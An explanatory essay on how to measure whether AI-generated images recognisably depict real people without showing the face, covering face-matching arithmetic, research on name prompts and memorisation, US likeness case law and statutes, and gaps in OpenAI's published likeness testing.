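# Measuring Whether Synthetic Images Are Recognizable as Real People Beyond the Face

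## What it means to recognize a person in a synthetic image

Image generators are AI models that produce pictures from text, other pictures, or both, and some of these pictures show real people. To check whether a generated picture depicts a real person, companies and researchers usually run software that finds a face in it and compares that face with stored photographs. But people also recognize one another by hair, build, tattoos, clothing, posture and the places where they expect to meet, so they can still recognize someone in a picture where the face is turned, covered or cropped. Whether a test can catch such a picture depends on what counts as recognizing a person in it.

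Suppose a user asks an image generator for a famous singer leaving the stage, and the image shows her from behind, with a silver braid down to her waist, a swallow tattooed on her left shoulder blade, a slight lean to the right, and stadium lights beyond her. Her face is not visible, but any fan would recognize her at once. Face-matching software would have nothing to compare and would return no match, which someone skimming the results could easily take to mean that the picture shows nobody in particular.

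### Four things that change the answer

Recognizability is the chance that a given observer, either a person or a machine, correctly identifies who an image depicts under stated conditions. It depends on the image, the person depicted, the observer, and the reference gallery, which is the set of stored images of known people that the observer compares with the new image.

Whether a synthetic image is recognizable as a particular person depends on who is looking and what they can compare it with. A stranger who has never heard of a singer sees only a woman with a long braid in her picture, but could probably pick her out in seconds if given twenty labeled concert photographs, all taken from behind. Her brother needs no photographs, and he might well recognize her in a winter coat with the braid tucked inside, when most fans would not. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) argue in *Persistent Identity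 Preservation in Generative Image Models* that a rater who does not know someone can compare an output with a reference photo but may miss the subtle traits that make it look like that person. They work at Phota Labs, which builds software for putting particular people into generated pictures. They recruited ten people for their human study, and only those ten and others who know them personally judged the outputs, about 1,000 pairs in all. This restriction on who could vote seems right, but the raters chose the picture they preferred overall, image quality included, so the votes do not isolate recognition.

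Machines differ as much as people do in whom they can recognize. A face matcher with a gallery can only return someone in the gallery. Other models have learned famous names and faces from the web and need no gallery. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, using a list of 500 celebrity names and no stored photographs. CLIP ranked the right name first for 88.7% of the test photographs, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. For a second collection, the paper used the number of photographs it held of each person as a rough proxy for exposure on the web. Accuracy was 16.0% for people with one photograph and 87.1% for people with more than fifty. All these photographs showed faces, so the results don't measure how well CLIP would recognize the singer's back, but they do show that recognition depends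 heavily on who the depicted person is.

General multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, can play the same role. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, Sony AI, 2026) compared fourteen of them as automatic judges, asking each whether an image contained any known character, logo or celebrity, and which one. The model the team chose answered the yes-or-no question correctly on 67.7% of nearly 15,000 test images. Where it correctly answered yes, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time. Because such a judge is fallible, a fan may still recognize someone in a picture for which it offers no name.

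### Where the face goes, and how the likeness gets in

An image can lack a face because the person has turned away, something covers the face, or the frame cuts it off. A person who turns away still shows hair, neck, shoulders and stance, and in profile or at three-quarters the software may detect a face and compute a score from the little that is visible. Under a mask, sunglasses or an editor's blur, the hairline and head shape often remain visible, and the software may measure the mask. A crop at the chin also removes short hair, but it can show hands, build and tattoos larger and more clearly than a full-length picture would. The singer's tattoo and most of her waist-length braid would still be visible after that crop. We can therefore infer little about cropped faces from results on masked ones. A face can also be present but too small. In tests by Ren and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2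 scored about 0.71 for facial similarity on larger faces and 0.56 on faces under a tenth of the image's height.

The word "correctly" in the definition of recognizability is hard to apply to synthetic images. A photograph depicts whoever stood in front of the camera, but a synthetic image has no such subject, so whether it depicts a particular real person depends on likeness. Likeness is whatever in an image makes it a depiction of that person, whether or not the face is visible. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes how a model trained on enough images of a person can replicate that person's "identifying features", a phrase that could cover more than the face. In practice, a synthetic image acquires a likeness in one of three ways.

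The most obvious way to get a recognizable person is to put their name in the prompt. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the names of 1,269 public figures on four open image models. "Jodie Foster" can produce the actress's face, while the made-up "Jolie Fuster" produces a plausible stranger. The more often people viewed someone's Wikipedia page, the closer the generated face tended to be to the real one, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model, so this route mostly exposes famous people. The name isn't strictly necessary. When Hoag and colleagues described characters, logos and celebrities without naming them, 27 to 28% of the prompts still produced something their judge recognized, though celebrities were recognized least often.

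Several current image generators accept a reference photograph along with an instruction and need no training on the person in it, so a former classmate is as exposed to imitation as a famous singer. The generator can also use whatever the photograph shows besides the face, such as a haircut or a tattooed forearm.

The third route is a model reproducing its training data without being asked to. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" made one model generate a real individual's face. They suspected that models had memorized pictures from online shops, which reuse the same photograph with different designs printed on the shirt. Of 108 product phrases they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open model, 43 reproduced at least one memorized picture layout, and some of the layouts included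 the person modeling the clothes. Even when the face was deformed or the picture showed only a torso, tattoos, haircut or pose could remain. The effect was weaker in newer models.

When an image is generated from a name or an upload, it is clear whom it is supposed to depict, and the only open question is whether it succeeds. When a model reproduces someone unprompted, there is no intended subject. One picture that Yarkoni and colleagues generated combined a tattoo from one real photograph with hair from another, so it may depict nobody, or two people in part. The definition by observers still applies here, since one can ask how likely the tattooed person's friends are to name that person. Closeness to a real face is not enough to identify whom a picture depicts. In the synthetic face collections that *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) covers, the ten real photographs nearest to a generated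 face most commonly belonged to six to eight different people.

### How face-matching software puts a number on it

Face-matching software finds a face, crops and aligns it, and feeds it to a neural network that turns it into a face embedding: a list of numbers, commonly 512 of them, computed so that photographs of the same person lie close together. The face-matching score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings a and b,

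cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from −1 to 1.

To show the arithmetic, suppose a generated face has the embedding (1, 2, 2), and the gallery holds one photograph each of Ana, Ben and Caro, who are invented, like the singer. Every embedding in this example has Euclidean length 3, so the denominator is always 3 × 3 = 9.

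| Gallery photograph | Embedding | Score against (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, −1, 2) | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Ben | (1, 2, −2) | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Caro | (2, 1, −2) | 0/9 = 0.00 |

Verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. With a threshold of 0.30, the answer is yes for Ana, because her score of 0.44 is above the threshold, and no for Ben. Identification means finding which person in the gallery, if any, the image shows, and here the result is Ana. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches that put the right person at the top of the list, measured over many images whose right answers are known.

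Without Ana in the gallery, Ben ranks first with 0.11. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) distinguishes closed retrieval, which assumes that the person is in the gallery and ranks the candidates, from open search, which must be able to reject them all. Here, closed retrieval would return Ben, while open search would apply the threshold and return no match. Rank-1 accuracy measures closed retrieval, so a system could score perfectly on it and still attach a name to every face a generator made up. This is a serious limitation for synthetic images, many of which depict no one.

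The invented scores are fairly close to real ones. On a set of celebrity photographs, Rubab and colleagues used ArcFace, a widely used face-matching network, and measured an average score of 0.49 for pairs showing the same person and 0.08 for pairs of strangers. The standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.12, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.30 would wrongly accept about 3% of the stranger pairs, a share called the false accept rate, and miss about 13% of the true pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.40 would lower the false accept rate to about 0.4% but increase the misses to about 30%. A match is hard to interpret without knowing the false accept rate. Ren and colleagues avoid picking a single threshold by plotting the share of outputs that match at each of a range of thresholds.

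The false accept rate also provides a baseline for synthetic images. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying the facial signs of rare diseases, includes a generator trained on patients' photographs. Its developers tested whether the synthetic faces revealed those patients' identities. At a threshold where 1% of other real photographs would falsely match the training photographs, only 0.17% of the synthetic faces matched under ArcFace, fewer than expected from chance resemblance.

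Large galleries make false matches more common. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the formula for systems that search by making one comparison per stored person. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false accept rate and N is the number of people in the gallery. When f is very small, this is roughly N times f. At a false accept rate of 3%, a search through 100 strangers produces a false match about 95% of the time. At one in a million, a search through 10,000 produces one about 1% of the time. When the prompt contains a name or the user uploads a photograph, the tester knows whom to compare and needs only verification, not a search. An unprompted likeness could be of anyone in the training data, so finding it requires searching a very large gallery, which makes false matches more likely.

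All of this requires a face, because without one there is no embedding and hence no score. How an evaluation handles missing scores can change its result. *MPIE-Bench* (2026) tests models that edit pictures of several people interacting. GPT-Image-2's average identity score was 0.576 over all 2,321 images and 0.638 over the 1,645 in which the software had matched every face that should have been visible. The open model ACE++ had a face-visible rate of 0.05. A hidden face lowers the score in a benchmark of faithful portraits, which at least signals a problem, but in a safety test, where a low score is good, it would be mistaken for success.

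### Linking, naming and context

A high face-matching score means that two images probably show the same person, but it doesn't reveal that person's name. Suppose someone photographs the singer's back at an airport without knowing who she is. Anyone who compares that photograph with the generated picture can link the two by the swallow tattoo without learning her name. Person re-identification, which means finding the same person again in images from other cameras, is this kind of linking. Naming someone requires information beyond the images themselves, such as a labeled gallery, a caption, or an observer's memory.

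Once a synthetic image has been linked to other images of a person, a single labeled one is enough to name them. Yarkoni and colleagues traced generated clothing models back to shop photographs by reverse image search and by browsing the sites, and could identify one of the people in them by name. Celebrities can be named even without a labeled photograph. Rubab and colleagues fitted a simple linear conversion from a face matcher's embeddings to CLIP's, which ranked the right name first out of 500 for up to 63.0% of the test faces, although the face matcher had never been trained on names as text. Private people are less vulnerable to that technique, but a captioned photograph on an employer's website can still identify them. A test should report linking and naming separately, because a test of naming alone would badly understate what a stalker with a folder of pictures could do.

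Observers can also recognize someone from things that are not part of the person, as when the stadium lights help a fan name the singer. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), which studies how AI models identify things in images generally, distinguishes a characteristic detail of the thing itself from something else in the image that can be identified on its own and points to the answer. The braid and the tattoo are details of the singer, while a banner with the name of her tour would be a pointer. Her stage jacket is harder to classify, because she is known for it but anyone can wear it. Clothing and setting are both non-facial cues, which are visible features outside the face that help to identify someone. Both raise recognizability, but it is much less clear that they make a picture a likeness of her.

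An experimenter can keep the context constant. In one task in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), a model has to decide whether the same person is wearing the head-mounted camera in two sets of video clips, with the reference clips in the prompt acting as the gallery. The apartment, housemates, camera rig and action are the same throughout, and the prompt includes the warning that "none of those are evidence of identity". A similar test for the singer would show fans a generated image with the same stage, lights and jacket but a different body, with no braid or tattoo, and ask them who it is. Fans who still name her have recognized the jacket or the stage. Whether a jacket and a stage can amount to someone's likeness is a legal question as well as an experimental one.

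## Legal rulings and statutes on likeness without a face

Judges have had to decide whether clothes, a setting or a body seen from behind can identify someone, mostly in disputes over advertising. According to Bariach and colleagues, about half of US states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Many other jurisdictions protect people's images under privacy law. A person who sues usually has to show first that the picture identified them. In three American cases, judges let people whose faces were not visible argue that point at trial. These were pretrial rulings, so the judges decided only that a jury could find the person identifiable.

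### A racing car, two bathers and a robot

Lothar Motschenbacher, a professional racing driver, decorated his cars so that fans could recognize them. They were solid red with a narrow white pinstripe, and his number, 11, sat on a white oval where other drivers had a circle. In 1970 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds made a television commercial for Winston cigarettes from a stock photograph with his car in the foreground. He was at the wheel, but his features were not visible. The company changed the 11 to 71, added a spoiler bearing the word "Winston", and gave the driver a speech balloon praising the cigarettes. Several viewers immediately recognized the car and inferred that Winston was sponsoring it.

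In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states, disagreed with a trial judge who had dismissed the case because the driver was anonymous. The judges accepted that Motschenbacher's own "likeness" was unrecognizable, but the markings were peculiar to his cars and had led some viewers to infer that he was driving, even though the car's number had been changed. They contrasted his case with that of a driver who had lost because a magazine photograph showed mainly the underside of his overturned car, with no distinctive markings and no sign of anyone inside. The ruling is awkward for someone testing an image generator because nothing on Motschenbacher's body identified him.

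New York's privacy statute, which covers the use of a person's "name, portrait or picture" in advertising, can apply to a photograph that doesn't show the face. In 1977, a photographer took a picture from behind of Susan Cohen and her four-year-old daughter bathing nude in a stream on a friend's land. Herbal Concepts used the picture in magazine advertisements for a cellulite product, and Cohen's husband, Ira, recognized them while leafing through one of the magazines. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc.* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals reasoned that a portrait presumably includes the face, so the legislature must have added "picture" to cover images that don't.

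The judges then set a two-part test. The person must be identifiable from the advertisement alone, and somebody must actually have identified them. On the first part, a judge weighs how clear the photograph is, how much of the identifying features it shows, and how distinctive those features are. The Cohens' hair, bone structure, body contours, stature and posture were enough for a jury to find that "someone familiar with the persons" could identify them. The judges added that two people seen together may be easier to recognize than either alone. A hand or foot without identifying features would not be enough. In an earlier Massachusetts case, one ear and part of the outline of the back of a boy's head were not enough either.

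Ira Cohen's evidence had a weakness because he had been at the stream and had chased the photographer away. The judges thought this might have helped him recognize the picture but did not disqualify him as a witness. An experimenter would have excluded him because he already knew that such a photograph existed.

The third case, *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), concerned one of a series of humorous Samsung magazine advertisements set in the future. It showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry, posed beside the game board from the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The advertising agency had chosen the outfit to resemble that of the show's hostess, Vanna White, and called the advertisement the "Vanna White" ad. White sued, and the Ninth Circuit made two rulings on identity that are easily confused.

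White's claim under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which protects a person's "likeness", failed. The judges held unanimously that a robot with mechanical features was not her likeness. They left open when a caricature might become one, and hinted that a mannequin molded to her exact features would be different. Her claim under California's common law, which judges develop case by case, survived by two votes to one. The majority held that this law protects identity, whatever means an advertiser uses to evoke it. They reasoned that if the law banned only nine specific methods, a clever advertiser would look for a tenth. They noted that many women have blond hair and wear gowns, and some turn letters while playing Scrabble, but only White did all of this on that set.

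Judge Alarcon, dissenting, thought the majority had confused White with her role as hostess. He argued that the hair and gown were common among game-show hostesses and that the set belonged to the show. He conceded that anyone who saw the advertisement would be reminded of White, but denied that it depicted her, because no reasonable juror could mistake a metal robot for a woman. The disagreement matters for measurement because the result would presumably depend on the question asked. Nearly everyone who knew the show would name White if asked whom the picture brings to mind, but almost no one would if asked who is in it.

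### When a distinctive tattoo was not enough

The singer in the first section would probably have a good case in New York, where her brother's testimony might be enough, but a more recent case in California suggests some caution about her tattoo. Kevin Brophy has a tattoo of a tiger battling a snake across his whole back. A designer used it as a starting point for the cover of a 2016 mixtape by the rapper Cardi B, digitally placing it on another man whose face is hidden. The jury rejected Brophy's claim, as Rothman (2022) reports in *Cardi B Wins Jury Verdict against Tattooed Plaintiff*. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *The risks of using a tattoo without consent*, suggests this was partly because Brophy offered no evidence that anyone had believed he was on the cover, and only his tattoo artist had noticed the resemblance. The judge later let the verdict stand, and HipHopHero quotes him as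 finding that jurors could reasonably have thought the tattoo "not sufficiently identifiable with Brophy". So a rare mark can fail to identify someone if hardly anybody knows whose it is, which a test that matched tattoos by software would miss.

None of these pictures came from an image generator, but the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals (2018), has held that a computer-generated image may count as a "portrait" under New York's statute. The court still ruled against the plaintiff, who had objected to a video game character, because she was not recognizable from it, and it cited *Cohen* for that requirement.

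### What the statutes and bills cover

The newest US federal law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), comes closest to stating that a person can be identifiable without a visible face. It criminalizes knowingly publishing certain intimate images of an "identifiable individual" without consent, including images made with AI. The person must appear "in whole or in part" in the image, and their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark, must be displayed in connection with it. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), began enforcing that duty in May 2026.

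Even so, C.A. Goldberg, a firm that represents victims, says in *Everything you need to know about the Take It Down Act* that it is unclear whether the law protects every victim whose face is not shown. The firm asks what happens when someone puts one woman's face on another woman's body. Under the law's wording, the woman whose body is used seems to qualify if a tattoo or birthmark shows. It is much less certain that ordinary build and posture, which counted in *Cohen*, are a "distinguishing characteristic". The word "appears" also fits poorly with a picture generated only from a prompt. Congress clearly meant to include such pictures, so "appears" has to mean something like "is depicted", which again depends on likeness.

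Section 3344, the California statute in White's case, is still in force. It bars knowingly using someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or selling without consent. A person is "readily identifiable" in a photograph if someone viewing it with the naked eye can reasonably determine that the person shown is the one complaining. This test does not require a face, and it is closer to verification than to identification because the complainant is already known. But the definition covers photographs, and the legislature did not define "likeness", the term a generated image may well have to satisfy.

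The European Union's AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic to a person. The word "resembles" is broad, and the definition does not mention the face. The Act mainly requires those who use AI professionally to disclose that such content is artificial, so it gives the depicted person no right to block it. Hermansen (2026), in the Danish news summary *Ny lov er trådt i kraft i Danmark*, reports that new rules under the Act took effect in August 2026, the date originally set for the disclosure duty.

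Denmark wants to go further and ban sharing realistic imitations of people without their consent. The bill seems to cover more than the faces and voices mentioned in the headline of Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). According to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), it covers lifelike representations of a person, including their voice and "overall appearance". The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, has had a picture of herself turned into a video without her consent, and B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) describes her aim as securing the right to one's own body and voice. The bill still needed parliament's approval in October 2026, and she hoped it would take effect at the new year. In December, Olson's *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (2026),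 a sponsored article by a lawyer, described it as a "new deepfake regime", but this does not establish whether parliament had passed it.

The American counterpart is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. The Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June 2026 with a replacement text, and a U.S. Senate committee version keeps that definition. A realistic picture of the singer's back could qualify, but White's robot almost certainly could not, because it does not realistically represent her. Under the version introduced in May, a company would not be liable merely for supplying a general image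 generator, but it could be liable for marketing a tool for making unauthorized replicas of a specific singer.

### Whose recognition counts

In *Cohen*, New York's highest court asked whether someone familiar with the person could recognize them, and at that stage of the case it accepted one husband's identification as enough. The lower court had split, with two judges asking whether other people could recognize the Cohens and two finding it enough that the Cohens could recognize themselves. In the lower court's *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc*, Justice Silverman argued that the test should be whether people recognize themselves, because the privacy statute protects a person's feelings, whereas defamation law protects their reputation with others. The higher court left the point open because neither plaintiff had testified to recognizing herself. If Silverman was right, almost any real photograph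 of someone would count as recognizable, and a synthetic one could count because of a mole that only the person knows about.

For a celebrity, the natural observer is the audience. The majority in White's case imagined a bald robot in a red number 23 basketball uniform, dunking with its tongue out, and thought any recent sports viewer would name Michael Jordan. In *Motschenbacher*, it was enough that some viewers recognized the car. Under section 3344, the observer is someone viewing with the naked eye, who need not know the person personally.

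The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses a "reasonable person" to judge whether a forgery, viewed as a whole, is indistinguishable from an authentic picture of the individual. Its definition of an identifiable individual specifies no observer, and neither does the phrase "readily identifiable" in the NO FAKES bill. In the EU definition the observer is "a person", who also judges whether the content looks authentic rather than who it shows.

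Bariach and colleagues try to draw a single definition of likeness from the case law. They define it as a visual depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents that person. This fits the tattoo case fairly well, but not White's common-law claim, which survived even though no one could have been uncertain whether the robot was her. Only her separate false endorsement claim depended on consumer confusion. The definition would also exclude an obviously artificial drawing that everybody recognizes.

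A company may write its own likeness rules around public figures, but a test based on the *Cohen* standard needs observers who know the depicted person, even if another tool is more convenient. Experiments are needed to measure how often such observers recognize a body correctly.

### Parody, news and the fear of claiming too much

Alarcon also objected that the majority had given performers ownership of whole types. On their reasoning, he wrote, Gene Autry could have sued all other singing cowboys, and Sylvester Stallone could sue actors who play blue-collar boxers. The majority answered in a footnote that their ruling concerned only advertising that exploits a celebrity's fame by evoking the celebrity, and that a truly generic hostess would have infringed nobody's right. They added that the First Amendment would defeat most claims against parody and other expressive work. Alarcon was not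 persuaded by this distinction between commerce and expression, because the magazine whose parody the Supreme Court had protected in an earlier case was also sold for profit. He has a point, although the limit in the footnote would protect most singing cowboys from suit.

The NO FAKES bill has raised the same worry. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship and miss the real privacy harms. Senator Blackburn's office replies, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, that the bill excludes some replicas on First Amendment grounds and that the revised version adds a counter-notice procedure to protect speech. The text introduced in May exempted genuine news, commentary, satire and parody, as well as documentaries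 that do not pass a replica off as authentic footage, but none of these exemptions applied to sexually explicit replicas.

Congress put a similar limit in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose criminal offenses involving adults do not cover matters of public concern. The removal duty has no such limit, and a platform that takes down an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. Platforms have 48 hours to decide and face no penalty for removing too much, so they have a reason to accept weak claims that a faceless picture shows the complainant.

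Most of these exemptions depend on how someone uses a picture. A satirical image of a politician from behind can be lawful and still recognizable. An evaluation can therefore count hair, build and setting toward recognizability without implying that a generator should refuse every picture that scores high. Alarcon's objection about roles is harder to address this way, because it concerns whether the picture is of the person at all. The test suggested earlier, which pairs the singer's stage and jacket with a different body, could help if it also asked fans whom the picture reminds them of.

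## What AI companies publish about likeness testing

In court, likeness depends on whether somebody can identify the person in a picture, but before releasing an image generator, developers mostly test whether its pictures break their own content rules. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests its developer ran. OpenAI has published several for its image and video models. In 2023 it counted how often its generator produced recognizable public figures. Its later cards contain more numbers but no such count, so they show less about likeness.

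### A count of famous faces in 2023

When OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 3, it wanted the system to produce no images of public figures. ChatGPT refused some requests, a blocklist caught certain names, and another step rewrote prompts to remove names. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, then checked the finished images for public figures. OpenAI had added some of these safeguards after a trial of an early version. Fewer than 2.6% of the trial images, about 3,500, showed a public figure, in some cases when the user had not asked for anyone by name.

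OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes two tests. In one, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts requesting public figures, and OpenAI ran them through DALL·E 3 with its safeguards on. A classifier identified which images contained faces, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images named the faces, and people reviewed the labeled faces. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version. Zero in 500 is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% for prompts like these.

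OpenAI repeated the procedure with 500 prompts from the trial that it already knew were likely to produce public figures. These were less explicit than the synthetic prompts because they came from real users. About 0.7% produced an image of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5%, approximately, produced images without public figures. Of the images produced, about 1.9% showed a public figure.

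The procedure could not count a famous person without a visible face. If DALL·E 3 had drawn the singer from behind, the classifier would have found no face, GPT-4 would have had nothing to name, and the reviewers would have had no labeled face to check. Her picture would have been counted in the 36.5%, along with pictures of strangers. This could still have happened with her name removed from the prompt, since OpenAI's rewriting step could leave the costume and setting in place. The 0.7% figure measures how often famous faces appeared. Leaving aside labeling errors, the rate for famous people is at least 0.7% and could be considerably higher.

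### From a ban to an opt-out

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and stopped trying to block images of adult public figures. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it still sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, as well as erotic, hateful and certain violent material. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behavior explained that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict.

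That list could be very long, because the model also accepted photographs. Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* describes uploading a selfie and asking the model to add a bear. The model garbled the lettering on his T-shirt and gave him an extra earbud, but he found the result "very clearly me". An opt-out list can stop a request that names a listed person. To stop a picture of that person requested without the name, the system has to recognize them, and OpenAI's passage on public figures doesn't report how often it does.

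The new policy also changed what counted as a failure in OpenAI's tests. One of the two main scores, "not_unsafe", is the share of test cases in which the system produced nothing that violated policy. With all safeguards on, the score was 0.971 on prompts from outside testers. A harmless portrait now counts as a success on this score whether it is perfectly recognizable as a senator or resembles no real person.

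The addendum does include a test of a classifier that OpenAI built to protect children. It sorts uploaded images by whether they show a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult, or neither. In a set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of the photorealistic people, and 90.5% of the images it flagged as showing a person really did. It does not identify the person. OpenAI does not report whether it works on people seen from behind. If it does, it could at least detect that the singer's picture shows a person.

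### Consent and the likeness row in Sora 2

OpenAI's policy for Sora 2, the video generator it released in September 2025, was much stricter. The company said it would block videos that included real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo, which let users control who could put them in a video. A system that enforces this rule has to distinguish real people from invented ones, whether or not they face the camera.

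OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how well its safeguards block adult nudity and sexual content, with a separate row for videos labeled "With Use of Likeness." OpenAI ran adversarial prompts, which testers write to provoke forbidden output, through a version of the model without the usual refusals. It then graded the resulting videos and checked how many of the unsafe ones its safeguards blocked. The safeguards caught 98.40% of the unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness, compared with 96.04% of those that did not. They also let through 97.60% of the acceptable videos in the likeness row. The table has no row for videos of fully clothed people who never consented, although these also break the policy on real people.

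By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed the rule. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that they had consent. This protects people only if users tell the truth, and OpenAI did not report how often they did. Its definition of likeness was broader than the face and included appearance and voice. People who had registered themselves as characters, the new name for cameos, could also see every video that used their character, including other users' drafts. This let the person who knew the likeness best review it, even in a video shot entirely from behind. This review covered only videos made with the character feature, though, and Sora closed in April 2026.

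### What the Images cards count

In 2026 OpenAI published cards for two generations of its ChatGPT image generator. In both, it warned that greater realism could make deepfakes of real people more convincing and reported testing the safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports safety results for 3,112 images generated in standard mode. An automated grader judged each image ten times and by consensus found that 685 violated policy. A safety model that checks images caught 598 of these, and a separate check on prompts caught another 60, for a total of 658 (96.1%). The remaining 27 would have reached the user, so OpenAI counted 99.1% of all outputs as safe. The card does not break these results down by type of harm, so it has no figure for depictions of real people.

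The 96.1% also depends on the grader, because a compromising picture is counted only if the grader recognizes it as a violation. When the violation is showing a particular real person, the grader has to recognize that person. If 100 more of the images were compromising pictures of real people seen from behind, and the grader and the safeguards both classified those people as invented, the published figure would still be 96.1%, but the true share caught would be 658 out of 785, or 84%. The 100 images are hypothetical, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many such images there were.

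OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, does separate the results by policy. Depictions of real people come under "Other", a category that also includes religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts (tricks for getting around safeguards) and image-based requests. Here the main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, produced an unsafe image that the safeguards failed to block for 1.64% of the prompts. The differences between models in how often this happened mean little, because OpenAI found none of them statistically significant:

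| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image shown | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |
| Unsafe image blocked | 25.6% | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Safe image generated | 72.3% | 74.5% | 77.9% |

OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in the category. The three percentages for unsafe images shown fit a total of about 914 prompts, which would mean 15 unsafe images for Sunburst, 14 for Flare and 19 for Images 2.0. If 100 of those prompts targeted real people, Sunburst's failure rate on them could be anywhere from zero to 15%, depending on how many of its 15 unsafe images showed a real person. Sunburst's 1.64% is therefore not a failure rate for likeness, although it is the closest number in the card.

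Some pictures are harmful only because they show a real person. A picture of a man in handcuffs is harmless if he is invented but potentially defamatory if he is a local teacher. Rules against fabricated depictions cannot work on such pictures unless something in the system recognizes the teacher. For other pictures, OpenAI could reasonably reply that it doesn't need to count recognizable people, since its rules allow pictures of adult public figures and it can block explicit images without knowing who is in them.

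### A safety model is not a face matcher

To do this, OpenAI now uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, a multimodal model it trained to reason about content policies. The model checks the prompt, any uploaded images and the finished picture, and the system blocks the image if the model finds a violation in any of them.

A face matcher works from a cropped face, while the safety model processes the whole picture and the text of the request. As far as OpenAI describes, the safety model has no gallery of faces, so it can recognize people only from what it learned in training or what the user supplied. For the singer seen from behind, it can use the braid, the tattoo, the stadium lights and, if the user typed it, her name. It could in principle block a degrading picture of her that face matching would miss.

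Detection probably relies heavily on the user's request. In the Images 2.0 test, the prompt check caught 60 violations that the image check had missed. A prompt check can block a request for a named person regardless of which way the person would face in the image. It is much less useful when the model reproduces someone from its training data unprompted, because the safety model then has to recognize the person from the image alone. It probably can't do this for a private person unless the image includes something like a name badge. Recognition is unreliable even for famous people, as Hoag and colleagues found with their automatic judge.

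The safety model is also harder to check from outside than face matching. When face-matching software fails on a turned head, it records that it found no face, and a tester who kept those records can count such cases. The safety model reports only whether a picture breaks policy. When it allows a picture, it may have recognized the singer and found no violation, or it may have detected only an unknown woman with a braid. OpenAI's published scores don't distinguish the two cases. To do so, the company would have to test recognition separately, using pictures whose subjects it already knows. Experiments are needed to determine how well multimodal models recognize people whose faces are hidden.

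### The dispute over Meta's Muse Image

In July 2026 Meta released an image generator called Muse Image. For three days, users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a generated picture. *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta did not notify the people depicted and that anyone who objected had to opt out. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. SAG-AFTRA, the largest American actors' union, advised its members to opt out. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) reports that the talent agency CAA objected to any use of a person's likeness without "clear, documented consent".

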